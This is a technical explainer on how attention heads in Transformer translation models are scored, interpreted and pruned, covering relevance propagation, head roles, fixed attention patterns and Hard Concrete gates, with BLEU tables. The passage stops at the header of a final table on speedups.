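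Suppose a neuron $z$ has a relevance of 8 and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1. The contributions add up to 4, so the inputs' shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and they receive relevance of 6 and 2. If the first input also receives 1 from another neuron that it feeds into, its total relevance is 7.

Negative contributions make the shares harder to interpret. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1, the sum is 2 and the shares are 150% and −50%, which still add up to 100%. Bach and colleagues intended the negative share, since the second input reduced the sum. But the shares become very large when the contributions nearly cancel, and they are undefined when the contributions add up to zero.

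| Contributions | Sum | Shares under the proportional rule | Shares if only positive contributions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 150% and −50% | 100% and 0% |
| 3 and −2.9 | 0.1 | 3,000% and −2,900% | 100% and 0% |

The 2019 study used a common variant that adds a small number to the denominator to avoid division by zero, but near-cancellation is still a concern in Transformers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) shows that it can happen at residual connections, which every sublayer has. The paper also proves that a general form of the redistribution rule does not always conserve relevance when the network multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, as attention does.

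The last column of the table follows a rule that Voita, Sennrich and Titov used in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). They counted only positive contributions, because giving negative ones equal weight produced patterns that looked unreasonable when plotted. Both rules satisfy the conservation principle but produce very different scores for the same neuron. Bach and colleagues had warned that conservation alone doesn't determine a unique result or guarantee a meaningful one. Relevance scores therefore depend partly on the rule a researcher chooses.

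Voita and colleagues ignored activation functions when calculating relevance, as Ding and colleagues had done, because once a neuron's relevance is fixed, the function applied to its summed input doesn't change how that relevance is divided among its inputs. This argument doesn't cover the softmax or layer normalisation, where each output depends on several inputs in a more complicated way. The 2019 paper describes no approximations for these operations, but the 2020 paper added them for both.

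To score a head, Voita and colleagues added up the relevance of its neurons and divided the result by the total for all the heads in the layer. They then averaged this share over every token the model generated for a set of development sentences. In each encoder layer, a few heads scored far higher than the rest. This held for translation from English into Russian, German and French.

The result is of little use for comparing layers, because the shares in each layer add up to 100% however much the layer contributes. Positive and negative shares can also cancel in the average, a problem that the gradient score avoids by taking absolute values. Relevance is computed for the token that the model prefers, so a head can score highly for contributing to a mistranslation, whereas the gradient score depends on the reference translation.

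A high share of relevance doesn't show that a head is necessary. If two heads supply the same information, each may receive half the relevance, even though either would be enough alone. Chefer and colleagues fairly criticise the 2019 study for not evaluating its relevance scores directly, but the study did compare its ranking with the heads that survived pruning. That comparison is a more useful test of how much a head matters than a convincing heatmap.

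Later work has revised the propagation rules for Transformers and brought them closer to gradient methods. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that multiplying gradients by inputs breaks conservation in attention heads, so some heads may get too much credit and others too little. One remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants during propagation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines this with similar rules for other operations and uses the resulting coefficients in place of gradients. It compares both kinds of estimate with the measured effects of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who gave something to whom. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 with gradients and 0.956 with the RelP coefficients. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, so the evidence against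 gradient scores is weaker for heads than for feed-forward layers.

### When heads become unequal

Michel and colleagues also examined how differences between heads develop during training. They trained a smaller German–English model with 144 heads and repeated the greedy pruning experiment after each epoch (one pass through the training data). To make the epochs comparable, they reported BLEU as a percentage of the unpruned model's score at the same epoch.

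When Michel and colleagues removed heads during the first two epochs of training, the BLEU score fell linearly, by roughly 10% for each 10% of heads removed. From about the tenth epoch, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the score. In the blog post, they say that the split between important and unimportant heads begins as early as the third epoch. They conclude that heads start out about equally important, and that the important ones emerge early in training but not immediately.

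The later result is clear, although the loss is not small. A model that scores 30 BLEU loses 3 to 4.5 points if it keeps 85 to 90% of its score. The straight line in the early epochs is more ambiguous. The heads could have been equally important, or the gradient score could have been too inaccurate at that stage to rank them, since removing unequal heads in random order would also give a roughly straight line on average. Removing heads one at a time in the early epochs would help to separate the two explanations.

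Voita, Sennrich and Titov provide some indirect support for an early split. They used relevance propagation to track how much each source and target word influenced an English–French model's predictions during training. After about 20,000 batches, the distribution of influence was very close to its final state, and it changed only slowly after that. However, they measured the influence of words, and the same words could keep influencing a prediction even if the heads responsible for that influence changed.

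## What the important encoder heads attend to

A few heads in each encoder layer scored highly under relevance propagation. Voita and colleagues then examined some attention matrices, mainly from those heads, and identified three roles. A positional head attends to a neighbouring token, a syntactic head connects words in a particular grammatical relation, and a rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. The researchers wrote a test for each role and applied it to models trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, mostly news, and on 6 million pairs of film subtitles.

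### Confidence and positional heads

The simplest property they measured was confidence. For each token, they took the head's largest attention weight, ignoring any weight on the end-of-sentence marker, and averaged these values over a development set. If the largest weights for three tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the head's confidence is 0.7. A confident head usually concentrates on one token at a time, which can vary.

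Confidence agreed with relevance "to a reasonable extent", judging by plots of the two. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

A head counts as positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous token or the next one. The test does not depend on how large that weight is, so a head that put 0.3 on the previous token and less on every other token would pass. But all the positional heads in these models had a confidence above 0.8. They were also largely the same heads that ranked highest for relevance.

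### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Unlike Raganato and Tiedemann, Voita and colleagues scored each grammatical relation separately. The four they chose were subjects, direct objects, adjectives modifying nouns, and adverbs modifying verbs.

CoreNLP, an automatic parser, provided the correct links for a large set of sentences that the models had not seen in training. The verb-to-object score is the percentage of verbs with an object for which the head's largest weight at the verb fell on that object. The object-to-verb direction was scored separately. Because the parser makes mistakes, even a head that tracked grammar perfectly would score below 100.

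Many relations have a typical distance between their two words, so a positional head could look syntactic. For example, an English adjective usually comes right before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next token will find the noun most of the time. The baseline for each relation is therefore the accuracy of always choosing its most common relative position, and a head counts as syntactic only if it beats that baseline by at least 10%. The table gives the best head for each relation in the two English–Russian models, with the baseline after the slash.

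| Attention from → to | News | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The evidence is strong for objects and mixed for subjects. For adjectives, all four scores except adjective-to-noun on news are within two points of the baseline. Three of the four adverb heads are more than 10% above their baselines in relative terms, but none is 10 percentage points above, so whether they meet the 10% margin depends on how one reads it.

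The object of an English verb is often the next noun, so a head that attended to the nearest following noun might score well even on the verb-to-object relation without representing it. A baseline that used parts of speech as well as positions would be a harder test.

On the other hand, the best single head can understate what a model represents. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) describes two BERT heads that share one relation. One connects adjectives to nouns up to two positions away and the other covers longer distances, so neither would get a perfect score alone. Voita and colleagues also found several heads for the same relation. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) counts 17% of the heads in the unpruned encoder as syntactic, with some in every layer but the first. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*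 (2026) still applies a version of the head-scoring method to models like GPT-2.

The verb-to-subject score is much higher on subtitles than on news (77 against 45). Voita and colleagues guess that grammatical person is the reason, but did not test this. Russian verbs change their endings to agree with the subject, and about 91% of subjects in the news data are in the third person, so a model can usually get the ending right by default. In subtitles only 47% are, with 32% in the first person and 21% in the second. Subtitles also have shorter sentences, averaging 8 tokens against 24, and the subtitle model had more training data. Neither difference explains why the verb-to-object score is lower on subtitles (61 against 78), so something specific to the relation seems to be involved. Comparing Russian, German and French as target languages led to no firm conclusion about the effect of word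 endings.

### The rare-word head

The low-confidence head in the first layer attended to rare words. All four models (English into Russian, German and French on WMT data, and into Russian on subtitles) had such a head, and in each it was far more relevant than any other head in its layer.

Voita and colleagues tested the head's preference for rare tokens on sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common. On subtitles, the head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of these sentences, and to one of the two rarest in 83%. On WMT data, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than half. They give no chance level, but sentences average 8 tokens in the subtitles and 24 in the WMT data, so a random pick would find the rarest subtitle token about one time in eight, and one of the two rarest WMT tokens about one time in twelve. So the preference is real, although its benefit for translation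 is unclear.

### Replacing learned attention with fixed patterns

If many of the important heads attend only to neighbouring tokens, a model with those patterns fixed in advance should translate about as well as one that learns them. Two groups tested this in 2020.

In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020), Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann trained base-size Transformers in which seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer had fixed attention weights. Three of these heads attended only to the current, previous and next token respectively. Two covered the wider context, one to the left and one to the right. The last two covered the whole sentence, one favouring its end and the other its start. The eighth head learned its attention weights as usual. The fixed heads still learned what to copy from the tokens, and the decoder was unchanged.

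The wider-context patterns are more local than they sound. With positions counted from 0, the left-context head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

$$\frac{(j+1)^3}{\sum_{k=0}^{i-2}(k+1)^3}\qquad\text{for } j\le i-2$$

and gives the remaining positions nothing. At the sixth token, the first four tokens get weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64, so most of the weight is on the token two places back.

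The table shows BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers. The column for one learned head gives scores for a control model with a single head in each encoder layer and no fixed patterns.

| Direction | Training pairs | Eight learned | Seven fixed, one learned | One learned | Eight fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 | 24.64 |
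| German–English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 | 30.56 |
| English–German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | 26.26 | |
| German–English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 | |
| German–English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 | |
| Korean–English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 | |
| English–Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 28.67 | 31.45 |
| Vietnamese–English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 | 28.97 |

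With 2.9 million pairs, the fixed patterns lowered the score by about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. With 11.5 million pairs, they lowered it by up to 0.6. Raganato and colleagues describe this as no degradation, which seems to understate the loss a little. On the small data sets, the fixed patterns raised the score by 1.2 to 3.0 points, probably because a model can't learn even simple patterns reliably from so few sentences.

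The control makes the results on larger data less impressive. Leaving out seven heads per layer altogether lowered scores there by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, so the fixed patterns were replacing heads that contributed little. The patterns recovered between half and two thirds of that loss.

Raganato and colleagues also switched off each pattern in all the encoder layers of a trained model. For English–German with 2.9 million sentence pairs, BLEU fell by 3.05 points without the previous-token heads, 2.08 without the next-token heads, 1.42 without the left-context heads and only 0.58 without the learned heads. Removing the current-token heads changed almost nothing. The two patterns that mattered most are the ones Voita and colleagues found in positional heads. In the model with eight fixed heads, encoder attention depends only on position, so no encoder head can follow syntax or find rare words.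 Its BLEU score is still within 0.5 of the fully learned model's or above it.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) fixes self-attention in the decoder as well as the encoder. Each fixed head spreads its weight in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one token. Encoder heads centre on the previous or next token, and decoder heads on the previous or current one. A head centred on the previous token gives that token a weight of 0.40, its two neighbours 0.24 each, and the tokens two positions away from it 0.054 each. The table lists the paper's BLEU scores for translation out of English.

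| Target language (training pairs) | All learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | All fixed but one cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (197,000) | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| Japanese (223,000) | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Romanian (612,000) | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| German (4.5 million) | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| French (10.5 million) | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

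Fixing self-attention changed the score by no more than 0.7 points on the smaller data sets, including three for translation into English. The largest loss, 1.2 points, was on the largest data set. Learned attention may become more useful when there is enough text to learn it from, and the results with 11.5 million pairs are also weak evidence for this.

This is better evidence than the encoder experiment because the heads contributed a lot here. Removing self-attention from the English–Romanian model lowered its score from 33.0 to 27.0, and fixed patterns restored all but 0.1 of the loss. The choice of neighbours also mattered. On the small German data set, the best model scored 30.3, but the score was only 28.1 when all the encoder heads in the lowest and highest layers centred on the previous token, even though the middle layers still had heads for both neighbours. So the model benefits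 from covering both neighbours in the outer layers too, but it doesn't need to learn their positions.

### Where fixed patterns fail

Cross-attention can't use the target position directly, because a source sentence and its translation differ in length, so You et al. multiplied the position by the average length ratio. English sentences in the Japanese data average 22.9 tokens and their translations 16.0, a ratio of 1.43, so for the tenth Japanese token the heads centre on the fourteenth English token or one of its neighbours. Using fixed patterns for both cross-attention and self-attention lowered scores by 4.7 to 10.3 points across the eight data sets. The drop was largest for Japanese, at about half the score, which makes sense because Japanese puts the verb at the end. Scores also fell more on longer sentences.

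Learning the attention weights of just one head in the whole model, a cross-attention head in the last decoder layer, brought the models back to within 1.1 to 3.3 points of the original. When You and colleagues added more learned cross-attention heads, spreading them over several layers helped more than putting them all in one layer.

Fixed self-attention causes some smaller failures that BLEU scores barely reflect. You et al. tested whether models gave a correct German translation a higher probability than a version with one deliberate error. Fixing self-attention lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 87.5% to 85.8%, and the gap widened with the distance between subject and verb. Models also became worse at noticing a missing negation, which can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely affecting its BLEU score. For the negative article "kein", accuracy dropped from 91.4% to 88.3%,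 and to 79.9% when cross-attention was fixed as well.

Words with several meanings are another weak point. Raganato and colleagues used a similar test in which the wrong translation has the wrong sense of a German word. With seven fixed heads and one learned head, accuracy was 83.4%, close to the normal model's 83.1%. Switching off the learned head lowered it to 81.6%, and they conclude that this head specialises in extracting meaning. That may be right, but the model had trained with the head and had no chance to adapt to losing it. The model trained with eight fixed heads would be a fairer comparison, but they did not include it in this test.

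Adaptation is also the main limit on what substitution experiments can prove, because a model trained with fixed patterns can shift work to its other parts. When You and colleagues removed the feed-forward layers from four-layer models, the normal model lost 1.8 points and the one with fixed self-attention lost 3.2, so the fixed-attention model relied more on those layers. A deep decoder can also compensate. Switching off the learned encoder heads lowered the score of Raganato and colleagues' German–English model by 0.78 points with six decoder layers but by 4.05 with one. These experiments therefore show that a translation model can do without learned self-attention patterns, but not that the heads in a normally trained model do only what the fixed patterns do.

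### Fixed patterns in decoder-only models

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured how much adaptation matters in language models. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, they trained a model with 124 million parameters and replaced the attention weights of some heads with fixed patterns fitted to their averages. Replacing a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.77%. Replacing half of them raised it by 2.5%. In a separate comparison of timing, replacing a quarter of the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%, while replacing them after training raised it by 8.2%.

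Li and colleagues chose the heads whose attention varied least between texts, and these were not neighbour heads. The chosen heads put 19% of their weight on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. This is partly due to how the study measured variation. A head that spreads its weight over thousands of tokens can vary very little by this measure, while one that attends to the previous token 90% of the time varies a lot on the other 10%. So a head could pass the 2019 test for a positional head and still rank as a poor candidate for freezing.

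Fixing the attention weights in every layer harms a language model far more than a translation encoder. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained models with 500 million parameters whose attention weights didn't depend on the input. Perplexity on Wikipedia text roughly doubled, from 38.1 to between 79 and 85. When only every other layer had fixed attention weights, perplexity was 38.5 to 39.3. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of fixed attention also depends on the task. A small model with random fixed attention classified the sentiment of reviews slightly better than a normal model. On questions that required looking up an earlier item in the sequence, it answered only 11% correctly, while the normal model answered 100%.

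The results probably differ because an encoder-decoder model uses cross-attention to find the relevant source word, whereas a decoder-only model has to use self-attention. Fixing all the self-attention in a decoder-only model is therefore more like fixing both self-attention and cross-attention in an encoder-decoder model, which also failed badly.

### Roles chosen after seeing the attention maps

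Voita and colleagues looked for roles mainly in heads they already knew to be relevant, so it is not very surprising that the relevant heads turned out to have roles. If they had started with the least relevant heads, they might have found and named other patterns. Raganato and colleagues cite work from the same year that found two more types of head, one connecting the pieces of a split word and the other attending to question marks.

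This objection doesn't justify dismissing the roles, since the tests are explicit and apply equally to heads of low relevance. The same roles also appeared with three target languages and two kinds of text. Specialised heads also tended to survive pruning, which is evidence from a different method. The objection is stronger against the claim that the remaining heads have no function, because nobody searched those heads as carefully.

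The thresholds for assigning roles to heads are a separate problem. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) call the 10% margin "subjectively chosen" and point out that a few unusual sentences can inflate an average score. For BERT, they instead divide a head's average attention weight on the tokens that fit a role by its average weight on all tokens. They assign the role to the head if a significance test over 1,000 inputs indicates that the mean ratio is above 3.

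This makes the statistics sounder but also makes it easier for a head to qualify for a role. In a sentence of 25 tokens, the average attention weight is 0.04, so a head needs to put only 0.12 on a verb's subject to reach a ratio of 3. By this standard, only 9% of BERT's heads had no role, so having one would be weak evidence that a head is important. On average, 71% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, which attend to tokens at most two places away. The two labels often describe the same behaviour, which may partly explain why fixed local patterns work so well.

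Comparing the heads with those in untrained networks would help to show which scores are meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running an interpretability method on many randomised networks and checking whether the real network scores higher. Voita and colleagues report no such test. Positional heads would almost certainly pass it, since random weights are very unlikely to favour the same neighbour 90% of the time. The verb-to-object heads would probably pass too. The adverb heads are less certain to, because they are the best of 48 and score only a few points above the baseline.

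Retraining the same model from different random starting points would be another useful check. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that studying single heads amounts to cherry-picking unless researchers show that the heads are representative. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads in the Pythia language models form at similar points in training but in different places in the network. If translation models behave the same way, retraining could produce heads with the same roles in different positions.

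The most direct test of a syntactic role would be to switch off the heads for one relation and count the errors on that relation. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports this test on a model trained to rearrange sentences according to their grammar. Masking the heads for a relation lowered accuracy on many of the relations tested, while masking random heads had very little effect. The 2019 study includes no such test for translation, so it is unclear whether its verb-to-object heads help the model translate objects in particular.

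## Pruning heads with trained gates

Voita and colleagues had found roles for some of the encoder's heads, but translation might also depend on the rest. To test this, they attached a trainable gate to every head and continued training the model with a penalty on open gates. Unlike greedy pruning, this method lets the remaining weights adapt as heads are removed.

### Why it is hard to minimise the number of open gates

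A gate is a single number $g_i$ that multiplies the output of head $i$ before the layer combines its heads:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{Concat}(g_1\,\mathrm{head}_1,\dots,g_8\,\mathrm{head}_8)\,W^{O}$$

The gate works like the switch $\xi_h$ of Michel and colleagues, except that training sets its value. It doesn't depend on the input, so a closed head is closed for every sentence.

The obvious penalty is the number of gates that are not zero, known as the $L_0$ norm:

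$$L_0(g_1,\dots,g_h)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathbb{1}[g_i\neq 0]$$

The number of nonzero gates has no useful gradient for training, because it drops only when a gate reaches exactly zero. Lowering a gate from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Trying every combination is also impractical, since 48 gates can be open or closed in about 281 trillion ways.

A penalty on the sum of the gates' values would have a gradient, but training could reduce the penalty without pruning any heads. If a gate shrinks from 1 to 0.01 while the head's block of $W^O$ grows a hundredfold, the head contributes as much as before, but its penalty is a hundred times smaller.

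### Hard Concrete gates

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, avoided the problem by making the gates random. The model draws a new value for each gate on every training batch, and training adjusts the probabilities of the different values. The penalty is then the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly with these probabilities. Louizos and colleagues used the gates to remove neurons and feature maps from image classifiers, and Voita and colleagues applied them to heads.

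The gates follow what Louizos and colleagues call the Hard Concrete distribution. To draw a value, the computer picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$s=\mathrm{Sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \bar{s}=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad g=\min(1,\max(0,\bar{s}))$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a separate $\log\alpha$ for each head, while $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ are fixed, usually at $\beta=2/3$, $\gamma=-0.1$ and $\zeta=1.1$. The second step stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Without these two steps, a gate could get close to 0 but never reach it. The table shows three draws with $\log\alpha=0$.

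| $u$ | $s$ | $\bar{s}$ | Gate $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1 |

A gate is open whenever $\bar{s}$ is above zero, which means that $s$ is above $-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$, or 1/12 with these settings. Solving for $u$ gives the probability that the gate is not zero:

$$P(g\neq 0)=\mathrm{Sigmoid}\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

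With the usual settings, $\beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta)$ is 2/3 times $\log(0.1/1.1)$, or −1.60, so the probability is $\mathrm{Sigmoid}(\log\alpha+1.60)$. This is about 0.83 for $\log\alpha=0$ and about 0.08 for $\log\alpha=-4$. By the same reasoning, the gate is exactly 1 with probability $\mathrm{Sigmoid}(\log\alpha-1.60)$.

| $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Exactly 1 | Open (not 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
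| −4 | 0.917 | 0.079 | 0.004 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0.168 | 0.664 | 0.168 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.079 | 0.917 | 0.996 |

The full training objective is

$$L(\theta,\phi)=L_{\mathrm{xent}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{h}P(g_i\neq 0\mid\phi_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the Transformer's weights, $\phi$ for the gate parameters, and $L_{\mathrm{xent}}$ for the usual translation loss. Once the computer has drawn $u$, the gate is an ordinary function of $\log\alpha$, so the gradient of the translation loss can reach $\log\alpha$ like any other parameter.

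Closing an open gate lowers the penalty by about the coefficient $\lambda$, so training should keep a head if removing it would raise the translation loss by more than that. With $\lambda=0.05$, if closing a gate raises the translation loss by 0.03, the total loss falls by 0.02, and training will tend to close the gate. Voita and colleagues varied $\lambda$ to obtain models with different numbers of heads. They started each run from the fully trained model, which in early tests gave scores 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU higher than using the penalty from the beginning.

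### Why gates end up fully open or fully closed

Voita and colleagues found that almost every gate ended up either nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, even though the penalty pushes gates towards zero and nothing in the objective explicitly rewards a value of exactly 1. They attribute this to the noise. The model could compensate for a constant gate of 0.5 by doubling the head's output weights, but no fixed weights can compensate for a gate that is 0.2 on one batch and 0.9 on the next.

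A useful head therefore works better with a high $\log\alpha$. Raising it from 0 to 4 increases the share of draws that are exactly 1 from 17% to 92% and adds only 0.16$\lambda$ to the penalty. A gate with $\log\alpha=-4$ is exactly 0 in 92% of draws. In those draws, a small change in $\log\alpha$ has no effect on the translation, so a closed gate gets little signal to reopen.

After training, Voita and colleagues set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable. With the symmetric stretch used here, this keeps the heads whose $\log\alpha$ is positive. The result is an ordinary Transformer with fewer heads.

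### Pruning the encoder

In the first experiment, only the 48 encoder heads had gates. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder because a small drop in BLEU might otherwise have meant only that the decoder had learned to perform the removed heads' functions. The encoder's weights could still change, so its feed-forward networks and remaining heads could compensate.

The English–Russian news model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. The subtitle model kept only 4 and lost 0.25. Its encoder has six layers, so at least two of them had no attention left and processed each token separately. Subtitles probably need fewer heads because their sentences are much shorter.

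Voita and colleagues then examined which roles the remaining heads played in the subtitle models. An encoder pruned to 17 heads still had every role they had identified: positional heads, heads for each of the grammatical relations, and the rare-word head. This is unlikely to be luck, because the full model had a single dominant rare-word head in its first layer, and a random choice of 17 of the 48 heads would keep it only 35% of the time.

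As heads were pruned, some of the remaining ones took on new roles. Positional heads started to track grammatical relations as well, and some heads had two or more roles at once. Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are the last to be pruned. The results fit that conclusion, but a specialised head in a small encoder may not have been specialised before pruning, so the count of surviving roles somewhat overstates how many specialised heads survived.

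### Pruning all attention types, and training small models from scratch

In the second experiment, all 144 heads had gates. Voita and colleagues also trained models with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones, starting from random weights. The table gives the BLEU scores for English–Russian.

| Data | Heads (encoder / decoder / cross-attention) | Total | Pruned | From scratch |
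|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 29.6 (full model) | |
| News | 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| News | 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| News | 8 / 13 / 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| News | 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 32.4 (full model) | |
| Subtitles | 27 / 31 / 46 | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 13 / 17 / 31 | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
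| Subtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

Pruning almost half of the news model's heads did not lower its BLEU score, and pruning 60% lowered it by 0.24. Pruning removed encoder heads fastest, for reasons covered below under cross-attention. The subtitle model scored practically the same with 28 heads as with 104, so it may need even fewer.

The models trained from scratch did worse than the pruned models in every case. With 36 heads on news data, the pruned model was 0.54 points below the full one, and the model trained from scratch was another 0.50 below that. The two smallest differences, 0.01 and 0.15, could be noise, but the other five are between 0.25 and 0.50, and all seven favour the pruned model.

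Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with few of them. They note that research on removing individual weights had found the same pattern, and cite *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Training time could also explain part of the gap, since every pruned model started out fully trained and was then trained further.

### Mixed results in later work

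Behnke and Heafield (2020) got weaker results with the gates in *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, where they ran the original code on an English–German base model with an average score of 30.3 BLEU. Removing 22% of the heads lowered the score by 0.3 points, removing 53% by 2.0, and removing 67% by 4.3. They continued training for as long as the original model had taken and tried other learning rates, but the scores did not recover.

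Two other groups pruned English–German models with little loss, so the language pair is not the cause. Hsu, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Inference For Neural Machine Translation*, used Hard Concrete gates on a model with 12 encoder layers and one decoder layer. They cut the encoder heads from 96 to 22 but removed almost nothing from the decoder, which lost one of its eight cross-attention heads. BLEU fell only from 29.2 to 29.0. Pruning may have been easier because they trained the model on translations produced by stronger models, which are simpler to learn from than human translations.

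Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks*, pruned a base model from 144 heads to 56 and lost 0.18 points from a score of 27.32. Their gate involves no randomness. It is a step function of a trainable number $w$, 0 below zero and 1 above, plus a sawtooth:

$$\mathrm{TG}(w)=b(w)+\frac{Mw-\lfloor Mw\rfloor}{M}$$

Here $b$ is the step and $M$ is 100,000. The sawtooth never rises above 0.00001, so it barely affects the gate's value, but its slope is 1 almost everywhere, which provides a gradient. The penalty is the squared difference between the fraction of the network that remains and a chosen target.

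Setting a target is more convenient than tuning $\lambda$, which controls the number of heads only indirectly. In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) go further and let the user fix the exact number of heads to keep, while training determines which ones. They report a better trade-off between size and quality than the 2019 methods of Voita et al. and Michel et al. Even with more than 90% of its heads removed, their model scored about 30 BLEU on a small translation data set.

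Behnke and Heafield had more success when they pruned early in training. Their method follows the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network trains well because some part of it happens to start with good weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the full model briefly and save a copy.
2. Train a little longer and measure each head's confidence, the average of its largest attention weight.
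3. Remove the least confident heads.
4. Reset the remaining weights to the saved copy, and repeat from step 2.
5. When enough heads are gone, train the model to the end.

They tested this on a large Turkish–English model with 144 heads. The average BLEU score over three test sets rose by 0.1 with 67% of the heads removed, but fell by 0.1 with 72% removed and by 0.6 with 78% removed. These results are much better than those from the gates, although the language pair and model size also differ. It is a little surprising that confidence works so well as a criterion, since it would tend to remove heads like the rare-word head, which had low confidence but high relevance.

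The method also worked on an English–German student, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. Removing 75% of its encoder heads lowered the average score from 37.2 to 37.0. A model trained from scratch with the same configuration scored 36.6. Behnke and Heafield write that the gap between the two widens as more heads are removed, but here it peaks at 0.4 and falls back to 0.2 when 88% are removed.

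At moderate levels of pruning, it hardly matters which encoder layers keep their heads. Two versions of the student model that Behnke and Heafield entered in a 2020 competition had 12 encoder heads. One had two heads in every layer and the other had 2, 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4 from bottom to top, and both scored 32.4 on the competition's combined test set. With only six heads left, an encoder with one per layer scored 31.5, while one with 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3 scored 32.1. Hsu and colleagues also found that more heads remained in the deeper encoder layers of their standard model, but they found no clear pattern in the version with a simplified decoder.

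Pruning a large model isn't always better than training a small one from scratch. *Pruning Neural Machine Translation for Speed Using Group Lasso* (Behnke and Heafield, 2021) compares student models whose feed-forward networks were pruned with models of the same configurations trained from scratch. From English into German, the pruned models scored 0.2 to 0.9 BLEU higher. From Spanish into English, the scores differed by at most 0.1 BLEU. Reducing the Spanish training data to the size of the German set led to similar conclusions, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between the language pairs.

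BLEU may also understate the benefit. In the same study, an Estonian–English model with both heads and feed-forward connections pruned scored 30.4 BLEU, against 30.3 for one trained from scratch. On COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, they scored 53.0 and 50.7.

### How much faster pruned models are

Even when the software deletes heads instead of masking them, the speedup depends on how much of the running time those heads took up. Many of the large speedups reported for pruned translation models also come partly from other changes, which the table lists separately.

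| Model | Removed heads | Other changes in the comparison | Speed gain | BLEU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
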